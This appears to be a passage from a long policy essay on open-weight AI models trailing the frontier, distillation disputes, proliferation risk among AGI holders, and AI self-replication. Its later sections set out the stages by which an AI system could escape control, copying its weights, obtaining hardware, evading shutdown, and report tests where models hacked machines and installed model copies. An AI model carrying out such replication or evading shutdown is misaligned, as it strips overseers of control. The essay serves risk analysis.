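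*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, saying that a coordinated campaign had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts and peaked on 24 and 25 July with about 16,000 requests, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. OpenAI says it had blocked the campaign by 28 July, and attributes a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot.

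Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. According to International Business Times UK, the latest claims, about GPT-6 Astra, rest largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove them. The allegations mainly concern breaches of service agreements, and no court has ruled on them.

Part of the dispute is about whether distillation is wrong at all. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects that competitors distilled its models without permission and through fake accounts. In a 2026 open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued that learning from another model's outputs is a standard technique, and that the law should target only actual misappropriation.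 OpenAI later signed the letter. It can do so without contradiction because its terms of service generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

### How much of a rival's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the laboratories it accuses depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it sells closed models and supports export controls on chips, and a rival's success seems a weaker argument against those controls if the rival succeeded by copying. Moonshot has an equally clear interest in denying the claim.

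The published numbers show how many questions the rivals asked, but not how much they gained from the answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, whereas developers now pre-train large models on more than ten trillion. Distillation on this scale can't have replaced pre-training, but it could still have helped a lot with post-training, the stage at which developers teach models to reason and use tools, because a relatively small amount of good material makes a big difference there.

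OpenAI's figures explain even less about Kimi K3, because the campaign OpenAI describes peaked after K3 came out. They might help explain later models. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, but that claim is also unverified.

TecnoAndroid describes a study that found K3 unusually good at predicting and continuing Claude's reasoning, compared with other open models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. This suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text from Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text or how much it improved K3. The article also credits Moonshot with its own engineering advances, including a large cut in the memory K3 needs while running. Rostoum argues in her CEPA article that the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot shows that China has very talented researchers, whatever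 part distillation played.

According to Hindustan Times, Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or superior. This makes sense for distillation alone, because a developer can't distill a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer that adds its own improvements might still surpass the model it distilled.

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies can do with their own models. Better defences might provide a rougher test. According to International Business Times UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If its rivals depended heavily on Claude, their progress should now slow. But they reportedly switched to OpenAI's models,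 which had looser defences, so the test won't be very informative until most leading developers can block distillation at the same time.

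## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed frontier model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. Most measurements from 2026 fall between two and seven months.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag on each day, its researchers take the open-weight model with the highest score so far and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

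"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Requiring a higher best-estimate score increases the lag to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the 5 per cent rule may count K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro despite its lower best estimate.

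*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has newer figures, from 3 December. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The scores come from an index that the company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
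|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag shows no clear trend across these five models. The figures measure it at release, when it is smallest, and it then grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind by 3 December.

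The lag also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. In June 2026, Z.ai, another Beijing company, published GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4 3.4 months after that model's release, scoring 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight developers would need to reach that score.

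Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the frontier. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Overtaking seems unlikely, since developers of open-weight models learn partly from the closed ones.

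### Hacking

An average over many subjects can hide a longer or shorter lag in the abilities that would make a system dangerous online. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. The tasks range from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that usually take someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

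AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where they have to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on one network takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks knowledge of a necessary technique or because it can't sustain a long plan.

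Together, these results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that the results don't predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was an early test of that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that the model can build complete, working attacks on its own, an ability they first saw in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Also, having the same kind of ability doesn't make the two models equally good. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a somewhat longer lag, based on Epoch's index of hacking ability. His tests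 differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report another Epoch experiment, in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. Anyone who opened the resulting web page in one of those versions could have had files stolen from their computer. The researchers worked offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Starting from a published fix is also easier than finding an unknown flaw.

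### Why the measurements disagree

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks more easily than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make Epoch's four-month gap seven or eight months. This correction may be too large, because testers often run private benchmarks on open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

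Developers also choose which results to advertise. Moonshot published 35 comparisons for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 in 12 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 in 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, so by that test alone GLM-5.3 had no lag. But finding a flaw is only one step in attacking a real network, and a broader set of tests gives a better idea of what a model could do to one.

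The lag also varies by subject. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates it for 18 benchmarks and finds an average of just under five months, with almost no change over time. But in programming the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other subjects it grew moderately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. An AGI would have to be good at nearly everything, so the subjects with the longest lags might determine when an open-weight AGI appears.

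A benchmark score can also make a model look more useful than it is. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, open-weight models have gained more practical usefulness since early 2025 than the fairly steady lag suggests.

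All these measurements leave out closed models that developers have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than the lag behind the best public one.

Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the leading open-weight models, are much further behind the frontier in training compute than in benchmark scores. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro in 2026, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0, with about a tenth of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation and more efficient training probably explain much of why these models score so well with less compute, and training towards benchmarks may explain some of it.

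According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. The scores, however, suggest that a shortage of chips makes it hard to lead but has not stopped Chinese laboratories from following a few months behind.

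### When might an open-weight model equal GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, came out on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays at AISI's figure of four to seven months, an open-weight model will match Astra at hacking between early January and early April 2027. Barry's figure of six to seven months would put the date in March or early April, and AISI's older range of six to ten months would put it between March and July.

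General scores suggest that a downloadable model may soon match Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two days before Astra. But Epoch gives a 99 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, and general scores predict hacking ability poorly.

The projection depends on several assumptions:

- **The lag stays about the same after a large jump in ability.** AISI's range rests on only two open-weight models, both weaker than Mythos Preview.
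- **Followers can find enough compute and training data.** If Astra's hacking ability depends on a training run that they can't afford, they will take longer. They will also take longer if closed developers get better at blocking distillation.
- **Someone publishes the weights.** Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluations. Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, has sold access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without publishing the weights, and China's government could restrict publication. But Amazon published Ergo in December, and it takes only one willing developer with a strong enough model.
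- **Equal scores mean equal danger.** OpenAI's rating refers to attacks on well-defended systems, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. An open-weight model might match Astra in the simulation and still do worse against a well-run company.

The date could also come sooner if followers use AI systems to speed up their own research, or if someone steals Astra's weights, which would eliminate the lag for the thief.

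An open-weight model might also do more harm than Astra before it is as capable. OpenAI restricts who can use Astra's most dangerous abilities, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), for a total of 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone fill ten AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs more memory for the text it is working on. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so K3 needs at least two servers.

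Advice on how much hardware is needed varies widely. According to Tom's Hardware, the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 chips, while the set-up in Mozilla's report has 64 chips or more. Serving many customers takes far more hardware than running a few agents. Mozilla's report says K3 is open, but most people who have it can't run it.

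GLM-5.3 is more practical to run than K3 because it is only a quarter of the size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says that it has 700 billion weights, the same as GLM-5.2. The weights fit on three chips at 4 bits each, or on one eight-chip server at a byte each. GLM-5.3 was also the best open-weight model for hacking at the time.

People can rent these chips instead of buying them. An older H100 rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If a 141-gigabyte chip rents for somewhat more, at $3 an hour, a server for GLM-5.3 costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, and two servers for K3 cost about $35,000 a month. A small company could afford that, and a hobbyist could afford to rent them for an evening.

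Using an open-weight model on someone else's server is much cheaper still, because many customers share the chips. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long attempts on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Prices also keep falling. Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

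These customers do not hold a copy of the model, but if one host bans them, they can go to another or download the same model and run it on rented servers.

Smaller models catch up later. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. At that rate, a model with Astra's general ability could run on a good home computer by September 2027. The small model might take longer to match Astra on private tests or long tasks.

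### Who gains what, and when?

States and large companies gain the most in the first weeks, because they already have servers or can rent them. On the AISI projection, they could be running a model as capable as Astra early in 2027, and no foreign supplier could cut them off. The few states with leading AI companies would gain less than the others. Companies also need staff to run, secure and update the model, which is one reason large businesses still use closed models more often. In Mozilla's survey, 73 per cent of large businesses had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent had adopted open-weight models.

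Criminal groups with some money could run such a model almost as soon. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models at least as capable as GLM-5.2 to let criminals manage teams of hacking agents that break into a network and spread through it with only occasional human attention. Because the criminals would run the models themselves, no supplier would see their requests. There are already signs that attackers are interested in such agents. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source agents.

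Dangerous users don't always need open weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria are using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Closed models are easier to use for people who mainly want advice, and the safeguards evidently don't always stop them. Open weights matter more to people who want to run many agents for a long time without anyone watching.

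Individuals could use a downloadable model as capable as Astra through a hosting company within days of its publication, or rent their own server for a few hours at a time. To run one permanently on their own hardware, they would probably have to wait for a smaller model, perhaps until late 2027. If the first AGI needs much more memory than Kimi K3, individuals will have to wait longer, but the extra memory will make little difference to a state or large company that already has the servers.

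## Why does the number of holders matter?

Suppose that n holders each have a dangerous AGI, and that each has a chance p of connecting it to the Internet in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it isolated for the year is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them connects it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, so the values in this table are only illustrations.

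| Number of holders | Chance in one year if p = 0.1% | Chance in one year if p = 1% | Time until the chance reaches 50%, if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 14 years |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 25 days |

When each holder's probability p of connecting an AGI to the Internet is small, the risk that at least one of them does so depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of holders, n. A thousand holders with p = 0.1% create about the same risk as a hundred with p = 1%. Cutting every holder's p to a tenth would therefore reduce the risk about as much as removing nine out of ten holders.

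Sotos (2017) derived the formula behind the last column in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, which considered the risk of engineered plagues. Under this formula, the chance reaches 50 per cent after about 0.7/(n × p) years. As a rough count of the people who might one day be able to make a plague, he found that about 180,000 people had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). If only 2,755 people or organisations could afford the work, it would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and a geneticist with five papers may not know how to make a plague. But the comparison shows how much protection a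 high price can give, which is why the falling cost of building and running AI models matters here.

### When everyone means well

Even a holder who thinks carefully about the common good might connect a dangerous AGI to the Internet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of actors who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each actor goes ahead if they think the action would do more good than harm. If it would actually do more harm, a single actor who misjudges it is enough to make it happen. A larger group is more likely to include such an actor.

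For example, suppose the true value of connecting an AGI is −1, and each holder's estimate contains a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0. A holder goes ahead only if its estimate is above zero, and the chance of that is 16 per cent. The chance that at least one holder goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four holders and 97 per cent with twenty. This happens even though no holder is biased and the average of the twenty estimates would probably be close to −1.

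One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The actors can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't, each can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it, since an actor in that position is likely to be the most optimistic of the group. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. The actors can also let someone else decide, for instance by following the law or holding a majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant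 DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on safety guidelines.

These remedies are harder to apply to thousands of holders who don't know about each other. Obeying national law also moves the problem from holders to countries, because the country that views connecting AGIs most favourably will permit it. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that the curse is not inherent to collective action, since actors who know they are fallible will be more cautious. That is true, but a single holder who has never heard the argument, or doesn't accept it, could still connect an AGI.

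A more serious objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit it is unclear whether more conformity would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against them. The objection is weaker for AGI if an escape would be permanent, because society can learn from a dissenter's mistake only if it can recover from it.

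The same mathematics applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, because one refusal is enough to spoil them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason to worry about proliferation, since a pause is harder to coordinate when more actors can do frontier AI development.

### Easy nukes

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made such a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to spread the secret to his colleagues to persuade them not to publish. Once it was out, governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Some people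 would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a technology like this, making the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

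If a technology lets one person cause a catastrophe, making most people less destructive hardly helps. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a disaster would take, and for the worst technologies one would be enough. He concludes that full protection would require near-total surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a device that continuously uploads sound and video. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots stay in power.

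Bostrom also describes a danger that needs only a few actors. If nuclear weapons had given a decisive advantage to whichever superpower struck first, two frightened governments could have destroyed civilisation even if nobody else had ever built a bomb. He also imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would do so first. Competing AGI developers could face a similar choice even if the technology were kept from everyone else.

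People disagree about whether AGI resembles easy nukes. AGI is more dangerous in one way, because almost everyone has a motive to use it, even if only to do their accounts, whereas someone who sets off a bomb usually wants to destroy something. But an AGI might be much easier to defend against than a bomb. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even with today's weak policing and global governance. Nielsen thinks many arguments about existential risk come down to which of these two worlds people believe they live in.

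### Why would anyone connect one?

Reducing the number of holders would do most to prevent malicious connections and least to prevent profitable ones.

Nearly every holder of an AGI has a motive to connect it to the Internet, because an AGI that can book, buy, write to people and run software is more useful and profitable than one that can't. Even if only one company had an AGI, that company could connect it on behalf of millions of customers. But *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, attributes past accidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions.

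A developer that would prefer to wait may connect its AGI to the Internet because a rival is about to. Going from a hundred holders to one would remove this motive, but going to five would not, because two rivals are enough for a race. Five holders would, however, find it easier than a hundred to agree on limits and check that the others were keeping to them.

Each additional holder of an AGI adds another chance that someone will carelessly leave a connection open or misread a safety test. Fewer holders would mean fewer mistakes, especially if the remaining holders had better engineers. But one large company may employ hundreds of people who could each make such a mistake, so the number of holders can understate the number of chances for error.

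**Ideology.** Some people might connect an AGI to the Internet on principle. In the online discussion of *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020), a commenter described two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One thought it would be morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing". The commenter admitted that the two were probably unrepresentative. Such people may be rare in the population but more common among AGI developers, because anyone who thinks AGI is a bad idea is less likely to spend years building one. Reducing the number of holders might therefore exclude fewer such people than their rarity in the population suggests.

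A few people want to do harm, like whoever gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that publishing weights is the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. If only a handful of screened organisations had the weights, there might be no malicious holder. But one of those holders could still be a hostile state, and there could still be malicious employees, thieves and paying customers.

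### Holders are neither independent nor alike

The formula is correct only if holders' decisions are independent. But holders may use the same security software, obey the same laws and react to the same news. Suppose a hundred holders all rely on one isolation program, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that connects every system. The chance that at least one AGI gets online in a given year is then 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, but if it happens, all hundred get online together. Competition links holders' decisions in another way, because once one holder profits from connecting its AGI, the others have a stronger reason to connect theirs.

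The formula also gives every holder the same p. Sotos points out that, for a given average p, differences between holders raise the chance that someone connects an AGI to the Internet. In the extreme case, one of a hundred holders is certain to connect its system and the rest never would. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that someone connects is 100 per cent.

Smaller differences between holders hardly change the overall risk, but they do change which policies would reduce it. Suppose that 90 careful holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of connecting an AGI to the Internet, and ten reckless ones each have a 9.1 per cent chance. The average is again 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one holder does so is 65 per cent. Removing all 90 careful holders would reduce it only to 61 per cent, while removing the ten reckless ones would reduce it to about 9 per cent. A policy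 that deters law-abiding companies but misses the reckless holders could therefore cut the number of holders by nine-tenths and barely reduce the risk.

### Would a few actors get there first?

In a 2020 post, Asya Bergal asked whether people should take seriously a scenario in which very many actors can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this scenario most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on compute, if individuals quickly gain access to more compute, and if organisations can't keep their software secret. She also raised the possibility that someone builds a safe AGI first but can't use it to protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

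Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that such a world was unlikely. He argued that a couple of people will be able to build an AGI before many can, and that one of them probably will. He expected that after that, "things will either get a lot worse or a lot better very quickly". If he is right, later holders hardly matter, because the first few will already have caused a disaster or made the world much safer.

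He still thought the possibility worth considering. When someone discovers how to build an AGI, powerful hardware might be so common that many people could copy the method at once. Or governments might succeed in restricting AGI research for a time while chips kept improving. If the ban eventually failed, there could then be more holders than if there had been no ban.

Another participant in the discussion of Bergal's post suggested that only about 1 per cent of the actors able to build an unaligned AGI (one with the wrong goals) might do so, because of laws or common knowledge of the danger. At that rate, it would take roughly a hundred capable actors before one did. The commenter who had met the two enthusiasts cited them as a reason to doubt this figure.

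Another commenter questioned whether the first AGI would have much influence. If progress is gradual, there might be one system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker ones at $100 million each, and a million weaker still at $10,000 each. Together the weaker systems would be more powerful than the leader. The commenter conceded that this would not hold if the best system were cheap to copy, because its owner could then run many copies.

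The evidence since 2020 makes Kokotajlo's reply harder to rely on. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking abilities of closed frontier models. If the lag were similar for AGI, the first developers would have only a few months to change the situation before the number of holders rose sharply. That might be enough time if an AGI speeds up research as much as some people expect, but a company that spends those months testing its AGI in isolation will not have changed anything in the outside world.

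### If nearly everyone connects

Developers already sell agents with Internet access. If they treat AGI the same way, any single holder will almost certainly connect its system, so additional holders make little difference to whether an AGI gets online.

The number of holders could still affect the chance of a disaster. Suppose a hundred independent systems are connected, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing serious harm that nobody manages to stop. The chance of at least one such disaster is then 63 per cent a year, but it falls to 1 per cent if the chance for each system is 0.01 per cent. The risk therefore also depends on how likely each system is to have harmful goals, how much it can do online, and how well everyone else can respond, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Sotos allows for such responses in his count of dangerous actors, since a good enough defence reduces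 the number who can cause a catastrophe.

The hundred systems might also be copies of one model. If the model has a dangerous flaw, the first few connections may reveal it, and later connections add less risk than the formula implies. They add more risk if each holder has retrained its copy, because holders then learn little about their own copies from another company's tests. If people do discover that the model is dangerous, they will have to get a hundred holders to disconnect it instead of one.

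## What would an Internet connection give an AGI?

With an Internet connection, an AGI could do most things without waiting for anyone. An AGI without a connection still affects the world through people, such as engineers who install code it has written and managers who follow its advice. Isolation therefore can't make a useful AGI safe, especially if people approve its work without reading it. But while people carry out every step, the AGI can act no faster than they do, and any of them may notice that something is wrong. The weights also stay where they are unless someone moves them.

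### What a connection adds

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful AI with every interface available to a remote worker, so it could order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.

An AGI connected to the Internet could also try to break into other computers, and it wouldn't need to break into many to do serious damage. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to the Associated Press's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An attacker who got into a few widely used software suppliers might cause similar disruption on purpose.

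A connected AGI could earn money or steal it. Anthropic has suggested that a self-copying model might cover its costs by selling its work through a freelancing website, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. With money, an AGI could rent servers and hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel, and those people might never learn who employed them. It might also get help by deception. Gary Marcus points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an AI could impersonate people and issue false commands.

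An AGI connected to the Internet would deal with many other AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* blog said in August 2026 that agents might eventually deal with each other more than people deal with each other or with agents. An AGI could cooperate with these agents or mislead them, and one bad agent can do harm even if the rest work properly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives the example of a hijacked trading agent that sells enough to push down a price. Other agents see the lower price and sell too, for sound reasons. Finding and isolating hijacked agents won't stop the fall, because the agents that are still selling haven't been hijacked.

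The most important thing an Internet connection would give an AGI is hardware on which to run copies of itself. Once a copy is running elsewhere, switching off the original no longer stops the AGI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that a system might move to outside hardware and either pay for it or run unnoticed at someone else's expense, and that then "there's no one to turn you off".

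### The stages of autonomous replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies and coping with unfamiliar obstacles. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. In general terms, a system would have to get through these stages:

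1. **Obtain the weights.** Those of an open-weight model are already public. A closed model's weights would have to leave the developer's data centre. An agent could instead use a stolen account to run the closed model from outside, but the developer could still cut it off.
2. **Obtain hardware**, by renting it or breaking into it.
3. **Run there.** The copy needs working software, instructions and tools as well as the weights.
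4. **Stay there**, by paying the bills or escaping the notice of whoever does.
5. **Repeat.** A copy that can't make further copies is a dead end.

A system that is fairly good at each of the five stages may still be bad at completing the whole sequence. With an 80 per cent chance of success at each stage, it would complete all five only a third of the time, though it may be able to try many times.

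Whether the copies multiply or die out depends on how fast they spread and how fast people remove them. If each copy makes r new copies a day and lasts L days before someone removes it, it makes R = r × L new copies on average. If a copy needs three days to make another and lasts ten, R is about 3.3, and each generation is more than three times the size of the last. If people remove copies after two days, R is about 0.67, and each escaped copy leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R), or three copies including itself, before they die out.

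Defenders therefore don't have to catch every copy immediately to stop the growth. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, research on computer viruses supports the idea of such a threshold, but also suggests that it falls towards zero in networks where a few machines have very many connections, so even a slow-spreading infection can persist there.

### What researchers have tested

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI researchers published in 2025, covers the stages separately rather than in sequence. On 15 of its 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is a lenient standard.

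AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers later tests of "simplified self-replication". Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. These were controlled tests, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers.

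In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research told a model to break into a second machine, copy a set of weights to it and start a working copy there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Models sometimes refused, so the table gives success rates excluding and including those runs.

| Model | Type | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
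|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Closed, August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Their results show that they can break in and install a model, but not that they can get out of a developer's data centre.

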